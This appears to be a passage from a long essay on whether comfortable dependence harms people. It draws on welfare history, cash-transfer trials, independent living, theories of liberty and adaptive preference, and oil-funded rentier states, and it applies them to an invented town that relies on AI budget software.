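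During the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, white working men claimed political rights and began to call wage labour independence, although they still relied on their employers. The shame of dependency moved to people outside wage labour, such as paupers and slaves, whose character was now used to explain their position. American reformers of the 1890s introduced "dependent" as a kinder word than "pauper", but it soon took on the same stigma. In the 1930s the US government created old-age and unemployment insurance, which people regarded as earned, alongside public assistance, which came with means tests, home visits and checks on morals. Fraser and Gordon point out that hardly anyone calls a pensioner or a defence contractor dependent, though both live on public money.

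The history of the word "dependency" shows that it conflates a source of income with a relation of power. It cannot show that Murray was wrong about what benefits do to people, and Fraser and Gordon say that they are not offering a causal analysis. Edward Sparer, a lawyer for the welfare rights movement of the 1960s, had already separated the income from the power. He saw nothing wrong in relying on a welfare cheque unless a better income was available. He wrote that the real problem was that claimants depended on "the whim of the caseworker". The political philosopher Philip Pettit would call this domination, because the caseworker has that power even if she never uses it. Sparer wanted to give claimants legal rights to the money, which would leave them just as reliant on it.

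### What happened when people received cash

Randomised trials can test whether support saps people's initiative, at least if willingness to work is a fair sign of it. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient*, reanalysed seven trials of government cash programmes and found no systematic evidence that they discouraged work. Two of the programmes were in Mexico, and the others were in Honduras, Indonesia, Morocco, Nicaragua and the Philippines. Only some attached conditions to the money. GSDRC, a development research service, explains that the team applied the same definitions to the original data from all seven trials, so that it could pool them and get a more precise answer than any single trial could give. Ribeiro, in *Do government income transfer programs tend to discourage work?*, notes one significant fall in work, among women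 in Honduras.

A later review, summarised in Ideas for India's *What broad lessons have we learned from 115 studies*, covered only unconditional cash transfers. It found that a transfer of a standard size raised the share of people working or looking for work by 4.6 percentage points. One explanation is that poor people who cannot borrow use the money to start earning.

Results differ in richer countries. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran a trial in Texas and Illinois that paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who received the larger sum were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less, and earned about $1,500 a year less than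 the comparison group. They did not find better jobs, and they spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. Their other income was about 13 cents lower for each extra dollar they received.

In American experiments of the 1960s and 1970s with a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, people had also worked less. The Institute for Research on Poverty reports that husbands in New Jersey cut their hours by less than 5 per cent. Their wives cut theirs by about 25 per cent, but this came to about 63 hours a year because few of them had worked much. In a more generous experiment in Seattle and Denver, husbands worked 9 per cent less and wives 20 per cent less.

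Murray was therefore right that money can reduce work, at least in the United States, but the reductions are too small to suggest that people lost the will to look after themselves. Three years may also be too short to show what lifelong support would do, because people who know the payments will end have a reason to keep their jobs. And working less does not have to mean losing control, since a mother who gives up her Saturday shift because she can now afford to is making a choice she didn't have before.

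The trials provide less evidence about Mill's worry, because people who receive cash still decide what to buy, whom to hire and how to spend their days. Mill was concerned with people whose affairs someone else runs. To test that concern, a trial would have to manage participants' affairs instead of giving them money.

### Independent living

Disabled people had more experience than most of having others manage their lives. Polio had paralysed Ed Roberts from the neck down. When he entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1962, he lived in the campus hospital because no dormitory could take the iron lung that helped him breathe. Other disabled students joined him there, and they began to hire and direct their own attendants. In 1972 disabled people in Berkeley founded the Center for Independent Living, which Roberts soon led. In 1975 the governor put him in charge of California's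 rehabilitation department, which had once judged him too disabled ever to work.

The movement used "independence" in a different sense from Murray. Its members wanted to decide who helped them, when and how, rather than manage without help, which would have been fatal for many of them. Adolf Ratzka brought the idea to Sweden in the 1980s and founded a cooperative through which disabled people employ their own assistants. He defined independent living as having the same choice and control in daily life that other people take for granted. By this standard, a man who needs an hour to dress himself and is then too tired to go out is less independent than one whose assistant dresses him in ten minutes.

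In a hypothetical case, two women each get the seven hours of help a day they need to get up, wash, dress and cook. Ruth employs her own assistant with a budget from the state. She interviewed the candidates, explained how she likes things done and set the hours. Helen relies on the only agency in her area, which chose her assistant and sets the schedule. Both assistants are skilled, punctual and kind, and both women might rate their satisfaction nine out of ten.

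Then each is offered a job that starts at seven in the morning. Ruth asks her assistant to come at half past five, and if he can't, she looks for someone who can. Helen asks the agency, whose first visits are at eight. Its staff are decent people and may well find a way to help her, but the agency decides whether she can take the job. The satisfaction scores would not have shown this difference, because neither woman had needed to change anything until then.

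Helen might still prefer her arrangement. Someone who employs her own assistant has to do the payroll and find cover when the assistant is ill, and in some places nobody applies for the job. If Helen could get a budget like Ruth's tomorrow but chose the agency to save herself the trouble, she would be delegating without giving up control. An agency could also let clients choose their assistants and set their own hours. Ruth's control doesn't guarantee that her assistant fares well, since he depends on her for his wages and may need protection from her.

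### Exit, voice and replacement

Comparing Ruth with Helen suggests three questions about any dependence. Can the person leave without losing something she needs? Can she get the helper to change what it does? Could she or somebody else take over the work? The economist Albert Hirschman popularized the terms "exit" and "voice" for the first two in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and the third is Mill's point about officials whom nobody can replace. With AI, voice would include being able to step in while a system is working.

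| Who depends on whom | Exit | Voice | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth on her assistant | She can dismiss him | She gives the instructions | Yes, if others apply |
| Helen on the only agency | Only by going without help | She can ask, and the agency decides | None nearby |
| A Pullman tenant on the company in 1885 | Only by moving away and perhaps losing his job | Almost none | None within the town |
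| An American pensioner on Social Security | Hardly, if it is her main income | A vote and a legal claim to the money | Savings or family, for some |
| The invented town on its budget software | Only by having no budget in April | A yearly vote that changes nothing | Nobody local can do the work |

People who depend on a provider are disempowered when, in practice, they can no longer leave it, take it to court or have a say in how it is run. Keeping one of these powers can be enough to keep some control. A shopper has no say in how a supermarket is run, but she can go to another one. A pensioner can't get her state pension elsewhere, but she can take the government to court over a missing payment and vote with millions of others who draw the same pension.

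Being able to replace a helper matters more than being able to leave or complain, because those two often depend on it. The right to leave is of little use if the only alternative is to go without help, and a complaint carries more weight when the helper knows the client could find someone else.

All three come in degrees, and they can disappear without anyone deciding that they should. Using a right to leave may mean a week's inconvenience in the first year and two years of retraining in the tenth, even if the contract hasn't changed. The only sure way to find out what remains is to try, for instance by having the council write one year's budget without the software while the software is still available.

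## Whether contentment shows that no harm was done, 1958 to 2025

Suppose the council writes one budget by hand, everyone finds it tedious, and the town goes back to the software. The residents know what they have given up and say they are happy. This doesn't prove that the loss did them no harm, because people can be content for bad reasons. Since the 1950s, philosophers and social scientists have argued about when contentment is good evidence that people are unharmed. They mostly had slaves, factory workers and poor villagers in mind, and some of their arguments don't apply well to comfortable people.

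### Berlin and the contented slave

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which a person has when others do not obstruct her, from positive liberty, which she has when she is her own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares a person's options to doors. Negative liberty depends on how many are open, while positive liberty is more about going through the right ones for the right reasons. A smoker on her way to buy cigarettes she wishes she didn't want has plenty of open doors but is not quite her own master.

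The contented slave is a problem for defining negative liberty as not being stopped from doing what you want. On that definition, a slave who wants only what his master allows is completely free, and his master could free him just by training him to want less. Berlin saw this problem in his lecture, where he remarked that by this definition a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to embrace the life he had invented for them would have liberated them. Some passages relied on the definition anyway, and he corrected the mistake when he republished the lecture in *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). There he said that freedom depends on which doors are open, whether or not anyone wants to go through them, so teaching a man to want only what he can get may make him happier or more secure but not freer.

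So contented people may be unfree. Berlin did not conclude that they must be badly off, because he thought liberty was one good among several and people sometimes reasonably give up part of it for another. His argument supports the claim that people can lose some of their control without minding, but it leaves open whether the loss harms them.

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, raised a serious objection in "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979). He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Londoners had to stop at lights every day, while only a minority would have worshipped in public, so by a simple count of obstructions Albania might have been the freer country. Nobody believes this, because worship matters more to people than driving without stopping at lights. But if measuring freedom requires knowing what matters to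 people, it again depends on their desires. Berlin had partly anticipated this in a footnote to his lecture, where he made freedom depend on how important each option is in a person's plan of life. So even on Berlin's account, a resident whose plans never included the town budget loses little freedom when she loses her say over it.

### Whether power can make people content

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who had fled the Nazis for the United States, thought that rich societies actually conditioned people as Berlin's imaginary tyrant did. He opens *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) by claiming that a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" prevails in advanced industrial civilisation.

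Marcuse argued that industry had become productive enough to release people from much of their work. Instead, advertisers and the mass media gave them new needs, such as the need to relax and have fun in the way advertisements suggest. He called these needs false because other people had imposed them in their own interest and because meeting them kept everyone working and competing. Meeting them is also pleasant. Someone who sees himself in his car, his hi-fi and his split-level house has little reason to oppose the system that supplies them, and as living standards rise, opposition starts to look irrational. Marcuse refused to count contentment in the system's favour because he thought the system had produced it.

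One problem with Marcuse's theory is that someone has to decide which needs are false. He said individuals must decide for themselves, but he discounted their answers unless they were free to do so. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked in 1970 how Marcuse had escaped the conditioning that affected everyone else. The theory is also hard to disprove, because under it both misery and happiness show that something is wrong. Within a few years of the book's publication, students from comfortable American homes were protesting in large numbers, and many of them had read it. This suggests that comfort does not stop people from objecting to how others run their society, although the students also faced the military draft.

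Steven Lukes, a British political sociologist, gave a more careful account in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by watching who got their way when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had pointed out that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming to a decision. Lukes added what he called the third dimension of power, the power to shape what people want so that no disagreement arises. If such power exists, a lack of complaints does not show that people consent.

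Lukes accepted that this requires evidence of what people would otherwise have wanted. One of his examples was Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and Crenson thought the company's reputation alone kept the subject off the agenda, without the company having to act. Lukes assumed the people of Gary would have preferred not to breathe poison.

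Comparing similar cities is a much better method than Marcuse's because the comparison could have produced the opposite result. But Lukes's reading of it depends on an interest that practically everyone shares, which is avoiding poisoned air. Sitting on a budget committee is different, because plenty of people don't want to do it.

The American political scientist James Scott doubted that power changes people's minds as much as this. In the late 1970s he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters had taken over much of the poor families' work. He reported in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) that poor villagers were respectful to rich ones in public but called them stingy in private. They also worked slowly, stole rice and tried to organise quiet boycotts. Scott extended the argument to slaves, serfs and others in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He called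 what subordinate people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say among themselves the "hidden transcript". The residents who would criticise George Pullman's town to Ely only if he did not name them fit this distinction very well.

Scott thought people rarely truly endorse their own subordination. He expected it mainly where many of them could hope to hold power over others one day, or where they were watched so closely that they had nowhere to talk freely. Lukes replied in the 2005 second edition of his book that some people hide their resentment while others really accept their position, so Scott's evidence does not rule out the third dimension of power.

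Scott's villagers also knew what they had lost, because they had lost wages. A woman whose AI assistant books her doctor's appointments has lost no wages and has no reason to fear complaining. If she says she is happy with it, she probably is. Scott's work suggests asking people what they think when nobody who provides for them can hear, which is a sensible check. But comfortable people could say they are content even then, and Lukes would still want to know how they came to be so easily satisfied.

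### The experience machine, forwards and backwards

Robert Nozick's experience machine challenges the idea that contentment is all that matters, without involving rulers or advertisers. In his 1974 version, people plug into a life of enjoyable illusion for two years at a time. In his 1989 version, they plug in for life, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reconstructs the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people would refuse to plug in, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them apart from any pleasure it brings. If so, well-being includes more than how people feel.

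Most people do refuse. Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 question about the machine to first-year students, and 66 out of 79 preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the question, worrying, for instance, that the machine might not work properly. Others cited responsibilities to their families, a reason that has nothing to do with what would be best for themselves.

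Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, suspected a simpler reason. In Nozick's question, choosing reality also means keeping one's current life, so people might refuse the machine only because they dislike leaving the life they know. In 2010 he published a reversed version. As The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to the door, tells the person who answers that she has spent her whole life on an experience machine, and asks whether she would like to come off it. De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives. He told others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third group that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

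Weijers tried to prevent people's preference for the status quo from favouring either answer. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were on the machine. Rowland (2017) asked 81 people online much the same question in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, but made Boris's two possible lives equally happy.

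| The choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Stay in reality or plug in to Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life or stay on it | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison or stay on it | 13% |
| Leave the machine for riches in Monaco or stay on it | 50% |
| Advise Boris, who would enjoy the machine far more | 45% |
| Advise Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 90% |

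Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things are "status quo bias". It weakens Nozick's lesson because people's answers to his question could reflect a preference either for reality or for what they already have. In the reversed version, about 84 per cent should have left the machine too if people cared only about reality, and hardly anyone if they cared only about staying put. In the version without details, 54 per cent left, so people seem to care about both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent and does not mention the prison, which makes the attachment to reality look much weaker than it was.

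These numbers are rough. Only 24 people answered the prison version, and De Brigard never asked his own students Nozick's original question, so the 84 per cent comes from a different group. It is also not always irrational to prefer the life one has. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Basil Smith has argued that people may have good reason to want to keep their existing relationships. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) returns to the reversed version and still takes it as evidence of bias.

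An earlier round of Weijers's survey measured the effect of the status quo more directly. In that round, 48 per cent of students thought Boris should take a place on a machine when he had only been offered one, compared with 60 per cent when he had already spent half his life on one. The status quo therefore seems to have added about 12 percentage points, much less than the gap between the answers to Nozick's question and the answers about Boris.

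That earlier round also told students that people on the machine still made their own decisions, whereas the later round told them that it only felt that way. This change in wording was the closest Weijers came to asking about control. Support for the machine was 60 per cent in the earlier round and 55 per cent in the later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rowland's survey is better evidence for Nozick, since 73 of the 81 people chose reality for Boris when it would not make him any happier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, but when asked to explain their choice, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris would lose no pleasure by living in reality, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters would choose it for him, in case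 reality matters too. The answers therefore show that people give reality some weight, but not how much. Rowland thinks many of them would give it up for a far more pleasant life.

The experience machine is also a poor model of comfortable dependence, because nearly everything its user believes about her life is false, whereas the invented town's roads really are smoother. In 2018 Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, and the share of participants who accepted rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. Comfortable dependence needs even less deception, since the town's residents are wrong at most about who makes the decisions.

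The reversed version is more useful for thinking about later generations. People who grow up without control over some part of their lives will probably want to keep things that way, just as their grandparents would have refused the change. Neither preference is much evidence of which life is better.

### Sour grapes and the widows of Singur

An adaptive preference is one that people form by adjusting, often without noticing, to the options they have. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer has an unmet desire for grapes, so nothing is wrong under a theory that counts only satisfied desires. Elster thought something was wrong, because the fox's lack of options had caused its preference without the fox noticing. He contrasted this with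 character planning, as when a Stoic deliberately trains himself to want less.

Elster proposed a test that can rule out that a preference is adaptive but cannot prove that it is. If a person wants to do something, and is free both to do it and not to do it, then a lack of options cannot explain why she wants it. A woman who could take a job but prefers to stay at home passes this test. If her family forbids her to work, the test cannot show whether her preference is adaptive, because she might have wanted to stay at home anyway.

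In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cited a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said that they were ill or in "indifferent" health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although Indian widows were generally worse off than widowers. Nearly all of the difference was in indifferent health, which 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows reported. Similar shares called themselves ill, 2.9 per cent of the widowers and 2.5 per cent of the widows. The women apparently recognised plain illness but expected so little that they did not think indifferent health worth mentioning.

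Sen relied on what people generally knew about the position of widows, so the answers alone do not show how ill these women were. Scott's argument also applies here, since a widow who lived on her relatives' goodwill might have known she was unwell and thought it unwise to tell an interviewer.

Explaining away what contented people say is also dangerous. The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has complained that others dismiss disabled people's reports of good lives as mere adaptation, even though disabled people know much more about their own lives than their critics do. The founders of the independent living movement had adapted to needing help, but they still noticed that they had too little control over it.

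### Adapting to plenty

Sen could doubt the widows' answers because there were other reasons, visible to an outsider, to think they were badly off. Comfortable people are doing well by nearly every outside measure, and we cannot tell from their high ratings of an AI system whether they have adapted to it. The only thing they clearly lack is control, and the dispute is about whether that lack harms them.

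The fox does not fit their case either, unless someone brings it grapes every morning until it forgets how to jump. That fox would not be deceiving itself about the grapes, because they are good. It might prefer being fed because jumping wastes effort or because it can no longer jump, and it would be equally satisfied in both cases.

Comfort can make people harder to please about material things. In 2002, Sen pointed out in the British Medical Journal that people in Kerala lived longer than people in other Indian states but reported more illness, while people in Bihar had much shorter lives and reported far less. Education and good medical care help people notice what is wrong with them. A comfortable population may likewise complain constantly about its services without ever asking who runs them.

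Elster's idea of a free choice still applies here, because it does not depend on anyone being poor. The test is whether people keep their preference when they have full information and a real alternative. In the invented town, fully informed residents would know that nobody local could write a budget, and they would have an honest estimate of what would happen if the supplier went bankrupt. A real alternative might be a staffed finance office that would cost each household £40 a year and be ready in time for the next budget. If the residents understood all this and still chose the software, it would be hard to argue that they liked it only because they had no other option.

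Residents of the town that uses the software might still choose it out of habit. One way to check is to offer the same choice to a similar town that still has its finance office and is thinking of buying the software. If each town keeps what it has, their choices are weak evidence of which arrangement is better. If both choose the software, the first town's contentment deserves much more weight. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check for status quo bias, the reversal test, in 2006.

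A weakness of this check is that people can be informed about an alternative without having experienced it. Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had known both, and a young resident of the first town has known only one way of making a budget. The town also has to ask while it can still train new staff in time, because staying is evidence only if people could leave, as Mill's slave could not.

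Sen's capability approach offers a way to describe what such people have lost, because it separates what a person achieves from what she could have achieved. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the approach into a formal model for judging whether AI systems benefit people. In the model, a person has resources x, such as money, books and an AI assistant, and characteristics c, such as good eyesight, and she lives in a society with conditions s. By using her resources in a certain way, f, she achieves a set of "functionings", b = f(x; s, c), which are the things she manages to do and be. Her freedom, Q, consists of every b she could reach by choosing different resources or using them differently.

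An AI assistant could improve the b that a person actually achieves while Q shrinks, for example if she loses a skill that was part of c. Her satisfaction might depend entirely on b. The model treats c as constant, so it would reveal this loss only if someone calculated Q before and after. London and Heidari say real assistance must help people advance projects that matter to them. A system could do that for years while the person became less able to take up any other project.

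### The kindly master

Philip Pettit argues that a person can be satisfied, suffer no interference and still be unfree. He asks readers to imagine a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone, but could interfere at any moment. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because the master dominates him, even though he would count as free if freedom were simply the absence of interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, which says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

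Pettit accepts some interference. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drinks cupboard, and the friend does him no wrong. But the slave needs what Pettit calls antipower, some means of holding his master to account. A kind master is not enough, because the slave still has no say in what happens if the master changes his mind.

Pettit presents his argument as an extension of Berlin's about the contented slave. Berlin argued that people cannot free themselves by no longer wanting to go through a closed door, and Pettit adds that they cannot do it by flattering the doorkeeper either. If open doors were enough, a slave could win his freedom by making himself agreeable to his master, which is absurd. So to be free, people need open doors and no doorkeeper who can close them as he pleases.

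Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defended negative liberty against this argument in 2008. They held that only probable interference reduces freedom, and that freedom depends on which actions a person can combine as well as which he can do singly. A slave who must flatter a kind master to stay out of trouble cannot both speak his mind and go unpunished, so he is already less free on the negative view. But if the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, the master's unused power takes no options away. Kramer imagined a giant who could easily rule a nearby community but wants only to live alone in the hills. He held that the neighbours are no less free because of the giant.

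Pettit's critics have also pointed out that enough neighbours acting together could overpower almost anyone. If people are unfree whenever others could interfere with them, everybody is always unfree. Pettit could reply that the law would hold the neighbours to account, but the law works only as long as enough people support it. He could also reply that the neighbours are unlikely to join forces, but then he would be relying on probabilities, as Carter and Kramer do.

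Carter and Kramer would disagree most with Pettit about a provider that has behaved well for years and seems certain to continue. Carter and Kramer would say that its clients have lost very little freedom, while Pettit would say that its record makes no difference to how free they are. I find neither view absurd.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that when nobody dominates people, they gain because they do not have to worry about another person's moods or try to keep him happy, and they can look others in the eye as equals. A contented resident who never thinks about the town's software supplier already has no such worries and flatters nobody. She still lacks equal standing, but if she doesn't value it, she may reasonably ask how its absence has harmed her. Pettit's argument therefore supports the claim that she is unfree better than the claim that she is worse off.

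Hamilton applies the argument to the algorithms that choose which advertisements and social media posts people see. He grants that AI may give people more free time and entertainment that suits their tastes. But technology companies can change what their users see whenever they like, and users can do little to hold them to account. In research Facebook helped carry out, people who saw more positive or more negative posts then wrote posts in the same mood. Hamilton accepts that newer studies have dispelled some of the fears about social media, but thinks the companies' power makes users less free even if nobody abuses it.

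Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton counts this as domination without interference. But the man hides his shopping because he expects the advertisements to appear, so Carter and Kramer could also say that he has lost an option. The two views differ more clearly on the fear that China could use TikTok to promote or hide content in the United States. Hamilton considers that power a problem even if nobody ever uses it, while Carter and Kramer would first ask how likely it is to be used.

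Users can delete their accounts, but Hamilton argues that avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up the internet almost entirely, even at work. People who left would also still live under politicians whom other users had helped to elect.

Automation might also free people from some masters. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that software cannot dominate anyone because it has no will of its own, and that it can replace officials whose decisions vary with their mood or hunger. Welfare claimants who depended on a caseworker's whim might well have preferred software. But Sparks and Jayaram say that citizens must be able to challenge the software's decisions and have equal influence over the people in charge of it, or it may pass on the will of its creators.

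Even if the invented town's supplier stayed honest and cheap for another ten years, it would meet these conditions only if it let residents appeal against a line in the budget to someone with the power to change it. The town would also need to find a person who understood the budget well enough to hear the appeal.

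## Oil states as a test of welfare without political leverage, 1970 to the present

The residents of the invented town still pay a local tax. If nobody heard their appeals, they could threaten to stop paying, which would soon leave the town short of money. A government funded by oil has much less to fear from such a threat. Several oil states have given their citizens good incomes and services for decades while allowing them little say in government, so they are the closest thing to a real test of whether people can live well for a long time without political power.

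### How outside money replaces bargaining

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state funded mainly by outside income, such as oil revenue. In economics, rent is income above the cost of production. Gulf oil often sells for many times what it costs to pump, and most of the difference is rent.

Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, in an essay mainly about Iran. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*, in which Beblawi narrowed the definition. Under his definition, foreigners must pay the rent, the state must receive it directly, and only a few people may take part in producing it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Luciani contrasted these "allocation states" with "production states", which have to raise money from their own economies.

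Suppose two governments each spend 100 a year. One collects 90 of it in taxes, and the other collects 5 and gets the rest from oil. If half the taxpayers stop paying, the first government loses 45 and has to negotiate with them or force them to pay. The second loses 2.5 and can ignore them. It may decide not to tax people at all, and people who pay nothing have less reason to ask where the money goes.

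*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) adds two other ways oil money might reduce people's demand for a say in government. A government can spend it on jobs and favours, so fewer people want change. The government can also use the money to stop people from forming groups independent of the state, the kind Tocqueville counted on to resist a strong government. Scholars disagree about whether governments do this on purpose. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions in the 1970s, while Ruth First found no consistent policy of holding back an independent business class in Libya.

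The theory is based on the history of England and France, where rulers conceded representation because they needed taxes. John Waterbury doubted that it fits the Middle East. He found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but hardly ever a demand that the government account for the money. If he is right, the region's rulers were not trading representation for taxes even before they had oil revenue, so oil did not end that bargaining.

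### What Kuwaitis receive and what they can decide

Kuwait is a partial exception because its rulers once relied on local merchants for money. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that the discovery of oil made the government less accountable to those merchants. By 1995 Kuwait's fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of its national output.

Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax. The state gives them free schooling and health care, cheap petrol and electricity, and help with housing. It also employs most of those who have jobs. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year's supply of basic food, officially to mark a national anniversary.

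Citizens have had more say in Kuwait than in the neighbouring monarchies. The emir chooses the prime minister, but voters elected fifty members of a parliament that could reject laws, question ministers and vote individual ministers out. However, the emir could close the parliament, as emirs did in 1976 and 1986. In May 2024 the current emir suspended it for up to four years.

Comfort has not stopped Kuwaitis from protesting against their government. In November 2011, nine months after the gift, protesters angry about alleged corruption forced their way into the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned that month. Kuwaitis could share their complaints in a press that was outspoken by Gulf standards and at the customary evening gatherings where men talk politics.

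About two-thirds of the people who live in Kuwait are not citizens. They build and clean the houses and staff many of the hospitals. Some are well-paid professionals, but many earn little, and for most the right to stay depends on an employer. None can vote. Kuwait is therefore not evidence that a whole society can be comfortable without power, because the citizens' comfort depends partly on the work of poorly paid noncitizens who have no vote either.

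Kuwaiti citizenship has turned out to be less secure than it looked. After the emir closed parliament, the government withdrew citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. They lost their political rights, and any benefits they kept now depended on the government's goodwill. Some had lived comfortably as Kuwaitis for decades. A survey of their satisfaction in 2023 would not have shown how exposed they were, and with parliament closed, no elected body could question ministers about the withdrawals. Political control helps protect people from this kind of risk.

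Qatar, a richer and smaller monarchy, held the first election to its national advisory council in 2021. In November 2024, about nine in ten voters approved constitutional changes that ended such elections. They may well have supported the changes sincerely, since the election had caused bitter arguments over which families were entitled to vote. But the result is weaker evidence than it looks that comfortable people do not mind having little say, because the emir had proposed the changes, Qatar has no political parties, and nobody could safely campaign for a no. By Elster's test, we can learn little from the vote about what Qataris would choose if they were free to choose otherwise.

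### Whether oil keeps people out of power

A few monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula are not enough to show whether oil is responsible, because they also share a religion, a history and a form of government. Ross collected data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and scored each one from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was. He tested whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, helped predict a country's score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, income, Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

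A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would score an estimated 1.5 points lower because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and usually pays private owners rather than the state.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross gives the example of a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. His model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if average income was $800 before the exports began, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Part of this pattern comes from the way Ross built income into his equation, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. But the pattern does fit Norway, Britain and the United States, where big oil discoveries did no visible damage to democracy.

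Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to become more democratic, as the theory predicts, and adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Adding government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and adding military spending by 6 per cent. Even added together, these reductions leave more than two-thirds of the effect unexplained. The link with military spending also makes it harder to draw lessons about comfort, because a quiet population may be frightened rather than satisfied.

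A footnote in Ross's paper contains a more serious problem. When he compared each country only with itself over time, a method known as fixed effects, oil no longer made a significant difference to democracy. This method controls for whatever stays constant about a country, such as its geography or colonial past. So perhaps the oil states were less democratic for old reasons unrelated to oil.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argues against the theory that resource income makes countries less democratic. Its case centres on how countries changed as their resource income grew, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as that income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. In the main statistical test, which covered 163 countries, oil income was if anything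 slightly good for democracy.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data to argue that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate the paper cites, this raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If the theory is about governments with money of their own, it could hardly have applied widely before the 1970s.

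They compared how often countries became democratic before and after 1980:

| Oil and gas income that makes a country a producer | Period | Yearly chance without oil | Yearly chance with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 per person | 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| Over $100 per person | 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 per person | 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| Over $500 per person | 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

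At the rates in the second row, a dictatorship without oil would have had a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic over the 22 years from 1981, and one with oil a 29 per cent chance. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparisons judged oil countries only against their own past. The oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the others changed much more, and these comparisons could not show that difference.

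Andersen and Ross are more convincing, mainly because their explanation predicts when the effect should begin. It also holds when they compare each country with itself over time. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In one version of their model, a large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They admit they cannot prove that the nationalisations caused the change. The years after 1980 also include the fall of communism, which opened the way to elections in many countries with little oil. Their models allow for democracy spreading within regions, but it is hard to be sure that they allow for it fully.

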